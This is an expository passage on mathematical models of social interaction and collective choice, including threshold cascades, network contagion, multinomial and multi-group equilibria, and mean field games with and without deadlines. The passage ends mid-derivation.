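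Real people probably have lasting tastes and also make occasional errors. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added errors to Granovetter's crowd and found that they made the group more predictable. The thresholds were normally distributed, at the critical standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, a quarter of the 100 simulated crowds of 100 people ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the rest failed. When people could act against their threshold, with an average error rate of 3 per cent, participation reached practically 100 per cent in every crowd within 25 rounds.

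Macy and Evtushenko call this a paradox, but the consistency condition explains it. A person who errs acts as if her threshold had shifted for that round. The errors in their simulation have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which raises the effective spread of thresholds from 12.2 to about 15. That is well above the level at which the low equilibrium disappears, so only the high one remains. The effect is reliable only in a large crowd. With ten people the outcome remained hard to predict, because a small crowd's thresholds differ more from the distribution they are drawn from and there are fewer chances for a lucky error.

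### People who see only their neighbours

The analysis so far assumes that everyone responds to the whole population. Granovetter doubted this. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50 per cent gives her friends twice the weight of strangers, and 48 people in her crowd of 100 are rioting. If 15 of her 20 friends are among them, she perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. In simulations with such friendships, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually ended with one rioter instead of 100. The altered crowd, which had one rioter to begin with, rarely exceeded five or ten.

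Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, went further and let people see only their neighbours in a sparse network. A person joins when a large enough fraction of her neighbours have. Someone with k neighbours is "vulnerable" if her threshold is at most 1/k, so that one neighbour is enough. A single joiner can then start a chain that reaches a substantial share of even an unlimited network, provided each vulnerable person passes the behaviour to more than one other on average:

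Σ k(k − 1) P(k) V(k) / z > 1

P(k) is the share of people who have k neighbours, V(k) is the share of people with k neighbours who are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. A random link leads to a person with k neighbours with probability kP(k)/z. If she is vulnerable, she can pass the behaviour on to her k − 1 other neighbours. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the same condition by checking whether the state in which nobody has joined is unstable, which is the earlier slope test applied at zero.

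The result can differ completely from the mean-field prediction. Suppose everyone in a population of 10,000 has a threshold of 18 per cent, and one person joins. If people respond to the whole population, nobody follows, because she is only 0.01 per cent of it. In a random network, anyone with up to five neighbours will join if she is one of them, and the condition for large cascades holds when people have on average between just over 1 and about 5.8 neighbours. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the approximate range as 1 to 1/φ, where φ is the common threshold, and explains why the two ends differ. Below an average of 1, the network consists of small disconnected pieces. Near the upper end, large cascades become rarer but larger, and then vanish because one person is too small a fraction of each person's neighbours.

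Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, let thresholds vary and find that more connections can help or hinder a cascade, depending on how many people have low thresholds. Watts's condition explains why. Doubling the number of neighbours roughly doubles the number of people to whom a vulnerable person can pass the behaviour, but it halves the highest threshold at which she is vulnerable. The extra connections help if more than half of the vulnerable people remain vulnerable.

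The mean-field equation is therefore a reasonable guide when people respond to sales figures, polls or a large circle of acquaintances, but it is poor at predicting whether a handful of people can start a cascade in a population where everyone watches four or five others.

### A steep response or a true jump

A sudden change in behaviour does not prove that there were two equilibria. In the car-sharing example, the critical J is €25.07. If J is €24, there is a single equilibrium at every h, but increasing h by €0.89 in the steepest region raises membership from 30 to 70 per cent. Without interaction, the same rise in membership would require increasing h by €10.49. If J is €26, above the critical value, membership jumps from 39 to 71 per cent. Yearly membership figures could look the same in both cases.

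Raising h in smaller steps can distinguish a true jump from a steep but continuous change. With J at €24, a one-cent rise in h never moves membership by more than about one percentage point, while with J at €26, one particular one-cent rise moves it by more than 30 points. The analyst has to hold h constant after each step until membership settles, because slow adjustment can spread a true jump over many periods.

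Another test is to reverse the change. If everyone responds to the average, a single-valued response retraces its path, and a loop implies a jump. With J at €26, though, the loop is only 13 cents wide and easy to miss. A loop can also appear without a large jump. Sethna and colleagues simulated particles that respond only to their nearest neighbours and found clear hysteresis without any large jump when the local fields varied enough. Perković, Dahmen and Sethna, in *Disorder-Induced Critical Phenomena in Hysteresis*, confirmed in much larger simulations that such loops are smooth when the variation is large and have a jump when it is small. People who watch only those near them could likewise follow different paths up and down without changing suddenly. A loop also appears if h moves faster than people respond.

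When nobody can raise and lower h, comparing several populations may help detect imitation. Michard and Bouchaud's *Theory of collective opinion shifts* compares the height and width of the peak in the speed of change. If populations differ only in how varied their tastes are, a peak half as wide is twice as high, because the same total change takes place in half the range. The same holds if h moved faster in some of them. If they differ in how close J is to its critical value, the slope f/(1 − Jf) makes the height proportional to the width to the power −2/3, so a peak half as wide is only about 1.6 times as high. The paper applies this to birth rates, mobile phones and applause. The exponent moves closer to −1 when people respond mainly to those near them, which makes imitation harder to distinguish from differences in taste. The comparison also applies only when J is below its critical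 value. Above it, the change is a true jump with no width, and an observer can establish only that it was faster than her measurements could resolve.

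## More than two options, several groups, and people who avoid the crowd

The models so far have two options and a single average that everyone responds to, and in almost all of them people like an option more when it is popular. Many real choices lack at least one of these features. Shoppers choose among several phone systems, pupils copy their friends more than the rest of the class, and drivers prefer the road that others avoid. The consistency condition extends to all of these cases, but several conclusions from the two-option model do not.

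### Three or more options

Brock and Durlauf extended their model to any finite number of options in *Multinomial choice with social interactions* (2003). Without the personal and group characteristics that Blume and colleagues include for estimation, the payoff from option l is

payoff(l) = k_l + J p_l + ε_l/β

Here k_l is the private payoff that everyone gets from the option, p_l is the share of people expected to choose it, and ε_l is a person's random taste for it, independent of her tastes for the other options. The usual choice for ε_l is the extreme-value distribution, because the difference between two such tastes is logistic. Consistency then requires, for every option at once,

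p_l = exp(β(k_l + J p_l)) / Σ_j exp(β(k_j + J p_j))

As before, K = βJ. J now multiplies an option's own share, so with two options K is twice as large as in the ±1 coding, and its critical value is 2 instead of 1.

Blume and colleagues report that with L equally attractive options, there are at least three solutions whenever K exceeds L. They explain that the threshold rises with L because a person with more options is more likely to have an exceptionally strong taste for one of them.

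This condition guarantees several equilibria, but with three or more options they already exist at lower values of K. Suppose there are three equally attractive options, and look for an equilibrium in which one has a share a and the other two have b = (1 − a)/2 each. Dividing the leading option's condition by that of another option gives a/b = exp(K(a − b)), or

K = ln(a/b) / (a − b)

At a = 2/3 and b = 1/6 this is 2 ln 4, or about 2.773. The even split is also an equilibrium at every K. If one option gains a point from the even split at the expense of the others, it is K/3 points above an even share in the next round, so the even split is stable until K = 3. The table gives the leading option's share in the lopsided equilibria and the share it must pass to reach it when the other two have equal shares.

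| K | Leader's share, stable equilibrium | Leader's share, tipping point | Is the even split stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | none | none | yes |
| 2.773 | 67% | 50% | yes |
| 2.9 | 77% | 38.5% | yes |
| 3.1 | 84% | none | no |

The lopsided equilibria first appear at K = 2.746, with the leader at about 59 per cent. Between that value and 3 there are four stable outcomes: the even split and one for each possible leader. Suppose three messaging apps keep adding features that work only between their own users, so the interaction slowly strengthens. The apps can stay level until K reaches 3, when one of them jumps to 81 per cent. If a regulator then weakens the interaction, the leader keeps its majority until K falls below 2.746. With two equally attractive options there is no such jump, because the lopsided equilibria grow gradually out of the even split.

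The gap widens as options are added. With ten equally attractive options, the even split is stable until K = 10, but a stable equilibrium in which one option has 90 per cent already exists at K = 4.94. An analyst who took the number of options as the critical value of K would wrongly rule out concentration over a wide range of interaction strengths. A large enough push, such as a launch campaign for one option, could move the market to a concentrated equilibrium well before the even split becomes unstable.

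### Several groups

Volpe divides the population into groups and lets each group respond differently to each of the others. The number J_kl measures how the average choice in group l affects members of group k, and these numbers form a matrix of influences. The effect need not be mutual, and it can be negative. There is now one consistency condition per group:

m_k = F_k(h_k + Σ_l J_kl m_l)

Volpe uses the 0/1 coding, so m_k is the share of group k that chooses option 1, and F_k describes tastes in that group.

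Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on a matrix D, whose entries are each J_kl multiplied by the density of people in group k who are close to indifferent. Each entry gives the change in group k's average in the next round per small change in group l's average. Some patterns of change across the groups keep their shape from round to round and are only multiplied by a number, called an eigenvalue of D. If every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, all small disturbances die out and the equilibrium is stable. If any is above 1 in absolute value, some disturbances grow.

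Volpe also proves that d stable equilibria must come with at least d − 1 unstable ones, so if every equilibrium passes the test, there can be only one. This happens when all influences are weak, and also when they are strong but run in only one direction. For example, if fans copy celebrities but celebrities ignore fans, every eigenvalue is zero, because a change among the celebrities never comes back to affect them.

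Finding all the equilibria can be laborious when there are many groups. Volpe gives a condition under which finding one unstable equilibrium is enough to show that at least two stable ones exist. The condition is that a single change of variables turns D into a matrix without negative entries everywhere, not just at one equilibrium. Such a change exists, for example, if the product of the influences along each closed chain of groups is zero or positive. It also exists if D is symmetric and each group's response to its own members is at least as strong as its responses to all other groups combined.

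One of Volpe's examples has two groups whose members decide whether to be vaccinated. Both groups lean towards vaccination, but each prefers to differ from the other. To put numbers on this, return to the ±1 coding with logistic tastes and β = 1. Let the private payoff be 0.1, the influence of one's own group 0.5 and the influence of the other group −b:

m₁ = tanh(0.1 + 0.5m₁ − bm₂)

m₂ = tanh(0.1 + 0.5m₂ − bm₁)

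Without social influence, 55 per cent of each group would choose vaccination. If b = 0.3, the only equilibrium has 56 per cent of each group vaccinated. If b = 0.9, an equilibrium with equal shares still exists, at 54 per cent, but it is unstable. If one group's average rises slightly and the other's falls by the same amount, the gap between them grows by a factor of about 1.4 (roughly 0.5 + 0.9) in the next round. In the two stable equilibria, 92 per cent of one group and 11 per cent of the other are vaccinated. Own-group influence alone could not produce this split, because at 0.5 it is only half the critical value.

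Volpe's condition holds here because the two negative influences multiply to a positive number. If we count the unvaccinated instead of the vaccinated in the second group, both cross-influences become positive, and the groups behave like two groups that imitate each other. This relabelling doesn't work for three groups that all avoid one another, because the product of the influences around the triangle is negative and no choice of labels can make all three positive.

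Aggregate data can hide the split completely. If the groups are equally large, about 51 per cent of the population is vaccinated in either stable equilibrium, compared with 54 per cent in the unstable one. An analyst who saw only the total would probably conclude that social influence hardly matters.

The social multiplier also becomes a matrix, (I − D)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that, in the milder case (b = 0.3), a campaign would persuade 100 extra people in the first group if nobody reacted to anyone else. Once everyone has responded, the first group has about 300 more vaccinated members and the second about 170 fewer. A study that followed only the first group would show a gain of about 300 people, although the net gain across both groups is about 125.

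### When people avoid the crowd

Suppose commuters choose between two equally good roads and dislike traffic. In the ±1 coding, let K = −2, so the consistency condition is m = tanh(−2m). The only solution is m = 0, an even split. Whether commuters reach it depends on when they revise their choices.

If all drivers respond every morning to the previous day's traffic, a small imbalance grows. Starting from 55 per cent on the first road, the share goes to 40, 69, 18, 93 and 3 per cent on the following days. It eventually alternates between about 98 and 2 per cent (m = ±0.957), with nearly everyone taking the road that was nearly empty the day before.

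If commuters revise one at a time, each sees the effect of earlier switches. In a large population, m changes at a rate proportional to tanh(−2m) − m, which always has the opposite sign to m, so the population moves steadily to the even split. If a randomly chosen fraction s of commuters revises each day, the new average is (1 − s)m + s·tanh(−2m). A small imbalance is then multiplied by 1 − 3s each day, so the alternation lasts only if s exceeds two thirds.

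Volpe's stability test assumes that everyone revises at once, so it classifies the even split as unstable. Volpe describes people who strongly avoid their own group as never settling because they are always dissatisfied with the outcome, which fits the case of simultaneous revision. But at an even split, every commuter is on the road she prefers given the traffic, and gradual revision takes the population there. Under gradual revision, stability requires only that the real part of each eigenvalue be below 1, so a large negative eigenvalue, such as −2, does not make the split unstable.

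The simultaneous version still matters when people try to predict the outcome by reasoning. A commuter expects an empty road, then realises that others expect the same, then realises that they have realised it too. The commuter's prediction switches back and forth, as the traffic does in the simultaneous version. For people who strongly want to avoid the crowd, experience with gradual adjustment is therefore a better guide than such reasoning.

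Avoidance can make a population more predictable. If 100 crowd-avoiding commuters revise their choice of road one at a time and draw a new taste each time, the share on each road typically differs from 50 per cent by about 3 percentage points, compared with 5 if they chose independently. This fits a conjecture by Blume and colleagues that negative interaction reduces the variation in group averages.

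When there are several groups, choices may not settle even if people revise them gradually. Suppose the first group wants to match the second, while the second wants to differ from the first, as when one set of teenagers keeps copying another's fashions. Let the cross-influences be 1.2 and −1.2, let each group also conform to its own members with strength a, and set β = 1 and the private payoffs to zero. The only equilibrium is an even split in both groups, where the eigenvalues are a ± 1.2i. The imaginary part means that a disturbance passes from one group to the other as it grows or shrinks.

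If a = 0.6, both eigenvalues have an absolute value of about 1.34, so the groups chase each other indefinitely when everyone revises at once. When people revise one at a time, the groups settle at the even split because the eigenvalues' real part is only 0.6. If a = 1.2, the chase continues even under gradual revision and in an unlimited population. Each group's share then swings between about 23 and 77 per cent, and a full cycle takes a little over six times the average interval between one person's revisions. Volpe suggests that school choice could involve a similar chase. If all families want high-achieving classmates for their children, and families of lower-achieving pupils respond strongly, the arrival of those pupils can change a school enough to trigger a larger movement away from it.

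### Whether fluctuations last in large mixed populations

Three papers from 2026 examine whether such fluctuations persist in large populations that mix different kinds of people. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) models people who revise their choice between two options one at a time, in random order. Conformists choose an option once its share reaches their threshold, nonconformists drop it once its share passes theirs, and imitators copy whoever currently earns the most. Earlier work had shown that a finite population of this kind may fluctuate forever. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that the fluctuations in the overall share shrink towards zero, with probability one, as the population grows.

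In their example, members of a community can sign up for a free flu shot, cancel and sign up again. Imitators make up 69 per cent of the population, nonconformists 19 per cent and conformists 12 per cent. When enrolment is below about 29 per cent, people who have signed up get the highest payoffs, and when it is above that level, people who have not signed up do. Imitators therefore push enrolment back towards 29 per cent from both sides, overshooting a little each time. The simulated swings shrink as the population grows from 100 to 400, because each person's switch changes the enrolled share by less.

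When everyone in a very large population responds to the same figure, the share choosing one of two options, we can expect that share not to cycle. A given share always produces the same response, so the share cannot rise through 40 per cent at one time and fall through it at another, as a cycle would require. Imitators' responses also depend on which people currently hold each option, so Aghaeeyan and Ramazi need a separate proof to cover them.

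*Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for people who arrive one at a time, look at the choices made so far and choose once. Some follow the majority, some avoid it and others maximise a payoff of their own. With two options, the share of people choosing each converges with probability one, however many types there are.

Convergence does not determine where the population ends up. *Balancing Morality and Economics* (Vyas, Devaraj and Kavitha, 2026) applies the two-option result to the choice between a clean and a polluting product. Rational buyers weigh the clean product's higher price against moral pressure, which grows with adoption until half the population has adopted the clean product and then declines. Suppose that, at a given price difference, rational buyers prefer the clean product only when its share is between 20 and 80 per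 cent. If everyone is rational, adoption ends at zero or 80 per cent. If 60 per cent of people follow the majority instead, it can also end at 40 per cent, with every rational buyer adopting and none of the followers. If the clean product is too expensive for any rational buyer, the followers can still keep adoption at 60 per cent, provided something first gets it past half.

With three or more options, Vyas, Das and colleagues show that the shares of people choosing each option can cycle forever. In their example, customers choose among a free standard queue, a moderate queue with a fee and an expensive premium queue. Some customers judge a queue by comparing themselves with people in the others. They rank moderate above standard and premium above moderate for comfort, but standard above premium because it is free, so their ranking is circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. If p₁, p₂ and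 p₃ are the shares in the standard, moderate and premium queues, these customers' payoffs are p₃ − p₂ for standard, p₁ − cp₃ for moderate and p₂ − p₁ for premium, where c measures how much moderate customers mind being outranked by premium ones.

Suppose everyone is like this, c = 4, and the first 300 customers have split evenly. Roughly the next 300 choose standard, until its share is four times premium's and moderate becomes more attractive. The following 300 choose moderate and the 300 after that choose premium, which brings the shares back to a third each. The cycle then starts again with about 1,200 customers in each stage. Each cycle takes four times as many customers as the last because past choices are permanent, so each new customer changes the shares less as the total grows. An observer watching for a short period could easily mistake one stage for a lasting trend. Vyas, Das and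 colleagues also find that customers who avoid crowded queues do not necessarily stop the cycles. With them present, cycles can occur even if a smaller part of the population makes these circular comparisons.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi infer from their result that large swings in real flu-shot enrolment would probably come from outside events, such as outbreaks or supply problems, and not from social learning alone. The inference is reasonable when there are two options, people revise at different times and everyone responds to the same overall share. It is much weaker if a reminder makes everyone reconsider on the same day, if one group is chasing another, or if people have a third option. (Populations that look ahead can cycle too, because of what they expect others to do later.)

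## Choosing before a deadline when switching is costly

In most of the models so far, people respond to what others are doing now or did last time. Someone facing a deadline must instead respond to what she expects others to be doing when it arrives. Suppose a company's staff use two calendar programs, and the company will start scheduling all meetings jointly on 1 June. Each employee wants to have the program that most of her colleagues will have on that date, but moving her calendar takes work. She has to decide how much of that work to do now based on which program she expects most of them to have by then.

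*On the convergence problem in mean field games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) analyses about the simplest game of this kind. Each agent holds −1 or +1 from time 0 to a deadline T. She controls only her switching rate a, which gives her a probability a·dt of switching in a short time dt. Maintaining the rate a reduces her payoff by a²/2 per unit of time. At the deadline she receives M if she holds +1 and −M if she holds −1, where M is the population's mean choice at that moment. Agents have no private preferences, and agreeing with others before the deadline does not affect their payoffs. *Socio-economic applications of finite state mean field games* (Gomes, Velho and Wolfram, 2014) had already used similar two-state games to model consumer choice and paradigm shifts in science.

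### One equation backwards, one forwards

Fix an expected M, and let z(t) be the advantage of holding +1 over −1 at time t, allowing for the chance to switch later. At the deadline z(T) = 2M. If M is positive, an agent at +1 stays where she is. An agent at −1 who works at rate a gains az per unit of time on average and pays a²/2. The difference is largest at a = z, where it equals z²/2. She therefore makes up z²/2 of her disadvantage per unit of time, and the disadvantage is smaller the more time she has left. Allowing for negative M as well, this gives

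dz/dt = z|z|/2, with z(T) = 2M

and the solution is

z(t) = 2M / (1 + |M|(T − t))

The population's movement follows from these rates. When z is positive, everyone at −1 switches at rate z and nobody leaves +1. When z is negative, the flow runs the other way. In both cases

dm/dt = z − |z|m, with m(0) = m₀

Adding up the rates over the whole period shows that a fraction 1/(1 + |M|T)² of those who start on the less rewarding side are still there at the deadline.

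These are the mean field game equations for this model. The backward equation, a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, gives the value of each position to an agent who plans optimally. The forward equation, a Kolmogorov equation, gives the resulting shares. The rates at time 0 depend on M, which is known only at the end, so an analyst can't just simulate the population from time 0. She has to guess M, solve for z backwards and for m forwards, and check whether the final average equals her guess.

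Here she can do this by hand. Let R(v) be the final mean choice of people who start at m₀ and expect v for ending at +1 and −v for ending at −1:

R(v) = 1 − (1 − m₀)/(1 + vT)² if v is positive or zero

R(v) = −1 + (1 + m₀)/(1 + |v|T)² if v is negative

The consistency condition is M = R(M). Multiplied out, it is a cubic equation:

T²M³ + T(2 − T)M|M| + (1 − 2T)M − m₀ = 0

When T = 1 and m₀ = 0.1 (55 per cent of agents start at +1), the cubic has three solutions. The table describes how agents behave in each solution.

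| Final mean M | Final share at +1 | Who works at switching | Their rate at the start and at the deadline | How many of them switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.682 | 84% | those at −1 | 0.81 and 1.36 | 65% |
| −0.115 | 44% | those at +1 | 0.21 and 0.23 | 20% |
| −0.530 | 23% | those at +1 | 0.69 and 1.06 | 57% |

In the last row, a 55 per cent majority dissolves because its members correctly expect it to. They switch at a higher rate as the deadline approaches because an agent still on the wrong side has less time left to change sides.

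The middle solution is a tipping point, but in expectations and not in current behaviour. If people expect a final mean of −0.10, their plans produce −0.09. If they expect −0.30, their plans produce −0.35. Repeated rounds of such reasoning therefore lead away from −0.115, towards one of the other two. (A large finite population reaches the solution that keeps the initial majority, here 0.682, for reasons that belong to a later section.)

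### The critical horizon

A solution that keeps the initial majority always exists. The number of equilibria therefore depends on whether the majority can also reverse. Suppose m₀ is positive and write n for the size of a negative M. A reversal requires

(1 − n)(1 + nT)² = 1 + m₀

At n = 0 the left-hand side equals 1, which is too small unless m₀ is zero. If T is at most 1/2, it only falls from there. If T is larger, it first rises to a peak at n = (2T − 1)/(3T), where its height is 4(T + 1)³/(27T), and then falls to zero. A reversal is possible when the peak reaches 1 + m₀. By symmetry, the boundary for either sign of m₀ is

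|m₀| = (2T − 1)²(T + 4)/(27T)

The critical horizon is the value of T between 1/2 and 2 that solves this equation. Cecchin and colleagues prove that there is one equilibrium when T is below it and three when T is above it. The critical horizon is 0.5 for a population that starts evenly split, 0.84 for a 55–45 split, 1.45 for a 75–25 split and 2 for a unanimous one. At T = 2, even if everyone starts at +1, 75 per cent can end at −1 because they expect that outcome.

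When the starting split is uneven, the reversed equilibria first appear well away from it. If 55 per cent start at +1, a final share of 36 per cent becomes self-fulfilling once T passes 0.84, although no share between 36 and 55 per cent is self-fulfilling. A slightly later deadline can therefore add an outcome very different from the one people are used to.

### Why more time acts like stronger interaction

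If agents have twice as long before the deadline, each can switch with the same probability at half the rate. Halving the rate cuts the cost per unit of time to a quarter, so the total cost halves. The reward for ending up with the majority stays the same, so it doubles relative to the cost of switching.

For other units, let the final reward be JM instead of M and the cost of effort ca²/2 instead of a²/2. The algebra is the same, with JT/c in place of T. Suppose agreeing with a unanimous crowd is worth €100 and disagreeing with it costs €100, so J is 100. Let c be 300 with time in months, so that a rate of one switch a month costs €150 a month. From an even split, several equilibria are possible if the deadline is more than six weeks away. Doubling the reward would cut this threshold to three weeks. The analyst therefore has to measure J and c before converting a horizon of 0.5 or 2 into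 a length of time.

When the population starts evenly split, the response R has slope 2T at zero, and the critical horizon is the T at which that slope reaches 1, just as K = 1 was the critical value for the hyperbolic tangent in the static model. The initial lean m₀ favors one option, as the private payoff h did in that model, because people who already hold an option can keep it for free. But a large enough h could always rule out the second equilibrium, whereas no initial majority can do so beyond T = 2.

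Whether a critical horizon exists depends on the cost function for effort. With a quadratic cost, a weak incentive produces only weak effort, so expecting a small majority cannot bring it about in a short time. *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* (Bardi and Fischer, 2017) gives an example in which agents move along a line at any speed up to a limit, with no cost for speed, and mildly prefer to be on the side where the average is. If they expect the average to lean even slightly to one side, they all move that way at full speed, and there are at least two equilibria for every deadline, however near. In a variant where agents respond more smoothly to incentives, the paper's construction yields several equilibria only when the horizon is long enough. A cost function chosen for convenience may therefore determine whether a short deadline ensures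 a unique equilibrium.

The number of equilibria also depends on whether people are rewarded for agreement throughout or only at the deadline. *On non-unique solutions in mean field games* (Hajek and Livesay, 2019) describes a "follow the crowd" game in which agents are penalized throughout for being in the minority and receive no separate reward at the end. The whole path of the average therefore matters, and the number of equilibria keeps growing with T. From an even split there is one equilibrium up to T = 1.57, three up to 4.71, five up to 7.85, and two more after each further 3.14. In the additional equilibria the population drifts to one side, comes back and finishes on the other, because people anticipate each reversal and move ahead of it. This cannot happen when the reward comes only at the deadline, because z never changes sign and everyone who moves goes the same way.

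Random switching can remove the extra equilibria. Hajek and Livesay let each agent also switch involuntarily at a background rate. Bayraktar and Zhang (2019), in *On non-uniqueness in mean field games*, prove that if this rate is at least 1/2, the equilibrium is unique for every horizon and starting split. At such rates, an agent who joins the expected majority early may be randomly switched out of it before she has gained much.

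### Adding private types

So far nobody has cared which option wins. Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti (2021), in *Polarization and coherence in mean field games*, give each agent a fixed private type, +ε or −ε, with half the population of each type whatever their starting choice. The final reward for holding +1 becomes M + ε for one type and M − ε for the other, and the reward for −1 is again the negative of this. Each type therefore behaves like the earlier population with a different v, and the consistency condition is the average of the two responses:

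M = ½R(M + ε) + ½R(M − ε)

The paper classifies equilibria in two ways, taking m₀ as positive. An equilibrium is polarised if the final average, M, is above ε or below −ε. The majority is then large enough that even people whose type favours the other option do better by joining it, so "polarised" here means a large majority on one side rather than two opposed camps. In an unpolarised equilibrium, M lies between −ε and ε, and each type moves towards its own option. An equilibrium is coherent if the final majority is on the same side as the initial one, and incoherent if it is on the other side.

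For m₀ = 0.25, where 62.5 per cent of agents start at +1, Dai Pra and colleagues divide the possible values of ε and T into nine regions. For each region, the table gives a point inside it, found by solving the consistency condition numerically.

| ε | T | Equilibria | Coherent, polarised | Coherent, unpolarised | Incoherent, polarised | Incoherent, unpolarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
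| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With weak types (ε = 0.3), the population at first behaves much as it did without them. There is one equilibrium with a large majority at +1, and then a pair with the majority reversed appears. As T grows, the smaller of the two reversed majorities shrinks until it is too small to sway the other type, and that equilibrium becomes unpolarised. By T = 8 there are also two equilibria in which +1 keeps a modest majority and the two types choose differently.

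With strong types (ε = 0.7), the equilibria appear in a different order as T increases. At T = 2 the only equilibrium has 53 per cent at +1, close to the even split that types alone would produce. At T = 5 there are two more, with 87 and 95 per cent at +1, although half the population would privately prefer −1. Equilibria with a large majority at −1 appear last, because overcoming the initial lean toward +1 requires a longer horizon.

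Between these cases, the number of equilibria can fall as the horizon lengthens, as Dai Pra and colleagues point out for ε near 0.5. The next table uses ε = 0.51, again with 62.5 per cent starting at +1.

| T | Final share at +1 in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 71%, 75%, 76% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 56%, 72%, 92% |
| 4 | 6%, 22%, 52%, 74%, 97% |

There is one equilibrium up to about T = 0.79, then three up to 0.81, one up to 1.18, three up to 2.79 and five beyond that. The number rises and falls because more time helps people follow their own type as well as the crowd. Rescaling time multiplies the whole final reward, including ε. At T = 0.5, people whose type favours −1 expect only a small gain from leaving +1 and few of them manage it, while the other type moves to +1 quickly, so the majority grows. At T = 1, the majority is large enough to win over both types. At T = 2,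 it can still do so, but those who prefer −1 also have time to reach it if they expect one another to try, so 56 per cent becomes self-fulfilling too.

The number of equilibria does not show how far apart they are. At T = 0.8 the three equilibria lie within five percentage points of one another, too close for any realistic survey to distinguish. At T = 2 there are also three, but they range from a near-even split to near-unanimity. The number can also rise and then fall as ε increases. At T = 3 there are three equilibria for ε = 0.3, five for ε = 0.51 and one for ε = 0.7.

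### A condition that guarantees one equilibrium

It would be useful to know in advance that a game has only one equilibrium, without solving it. The standard test is the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. Let G(x, m) be the cost of ending at option x when the population average is m, and let mₓ be the share at x. The condition is that for any two population states m and m′,

Σₓ [G(x, m) − G(x, m′)] (mₓ − m′ₓ) ≥ 0

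The costs people bear before the deadline must satisfy the same inequality. This means that when people move from some options to others, the costs of the options that gain people must not fall relative to the costs of those that lose them. *Mean field limit of a continuous time finite state game* (2010) interprets the two-state version as a penalty on crowded states.

A swap argument shows why this allows only one equilibrium. If there were two, A and B, from the same starting point, an agent in each would do at least as well with that equilibrium's plan as with the other's. This gives two inequalities. When they are added, the costs of effort cancel, because each plan appears once on either side, and the sum above, with A and B as the two states, must be at most zero. If the best plan is always unique, as it is with a quadratic cost of effort, the sum must be strictly negative whenever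 the plans differ. The condition rules out a negative sum, so A and B are the same.

Conformity fails the test for every pair of states. In the game with a deadline, the cost of ending at +1 is −m and the cost of ending at −1 is m, so the sum is −(m − m′)². For example, if the share at +1 rises from 55 to 65 per cent, the cost of ending at +1 falls by 0.2 and the cost of ending at −1 rises by 0.2, which makes the sum −0.04. Private types don't change this, because they add the same amount to the cost in both states and drop out of the difference.

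If agents want to end up in the minority instead, the sum is positive and there is only one equilibrium at every horizon. With T = 1, if 55 per cent of agents start at +1, 51.6 per cent are there at the deadline. As with the commuters, reasoning in rounds would not lead these agents to the equilibrium, because a small error would double and change direction in each round.

The inequality reverses when the condition is written for rewards, so it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a set of test problems for algorithms that learn equilibria, uses the reward form. One of its games has two beach bars and visitors who like company. The sum is positive in this game, which violates the condition in its reward form. When the preference for company is strong enough, there are exactly two stationary equilibria, with everyone at one bar or everyone at the other.

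A game that fails the test may still have a single equilibrium, as the conformity game does whenever T is below 1/2. Graber and Mészáros (2022), in *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games*, compare four conditions of this type, each of which can establish uniqueness under suitable assumptions, and show that none implies any other. They also show that the Lasry–Lions condition does not always guarantee a single equilibrium when agents have several equally good plans, which is the case where the swap argument needs its extra assumption.

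The argument also assumes that a plan leads to the same movements whatever the crowd does. If crowding changes how fast people move between options, following B's plan amid A's crowd no longer produces B's shares. Cecchin, Di Persio and Fraccarolo (2026), in *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian*, prove uniqueness for a class of such games, but only if costs rise with crowding fast enough to outweigh its effect on movement. Bardi and Fischer note a similar requirement for two separate populations, where each population's dislike of its own crowd must be stronger than the effect the populations have on each other.

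## Choosing with no deadline: consensus, cycles and expectations

Many collective choices have no date on which everyone must have decided. People who use a messaging app gain from being where their contacts are every day, and they can switch whenever they like. Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti (2018), in *Climb on the Bandwagon*, adapted the game with a deadline to this situation. Each agent again holds −1 or +1 and chooses a switching rate u, but now she receives a stream of payoffs that never ends. At each moment it is

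σm − u²/(2μ)

where σ is the option she holds and m is the current mean choice. The mobility μ is high when switching is cheap. (If agreeing with a unanimous crowd is worth J and effort costs cu²/2, then μ = J/c.) She discounts the future at rate λ, so a payoff that arrives after a time t counts for e^(−λt) of its value.

Let z again be the advantage of holding +1 over −1. An agent on the less valuable side switches at rate μ|z|, and the backward and forward equations of the previous section become

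dz/dt = (μ/2)z|z| + λz − 2m

dm/dt = μ(z − |z|m)

The term −2m appears because agents now earn the reward for agreement continuously, and the term λz comes from discounting. There is no final reward to fix z at the end. Instead, z must stay bounded, because no stream of payoffs between −1 and 1 can make one position worth more than 2/λ above the other. A solution in which z grows without limit is therefore not an equilibrium, but simulating forwards from an arbitrary starting z will nearly always produce one. The starting m is given, and the task is to find every starting z from which the path stays bounded.

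### When more than one path is self-fulfilling

Close to an even split, z and m are small and the terms that multiply them together hardly matter. What is left is dz/dt = λz − 2m and dm/dt = μz. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

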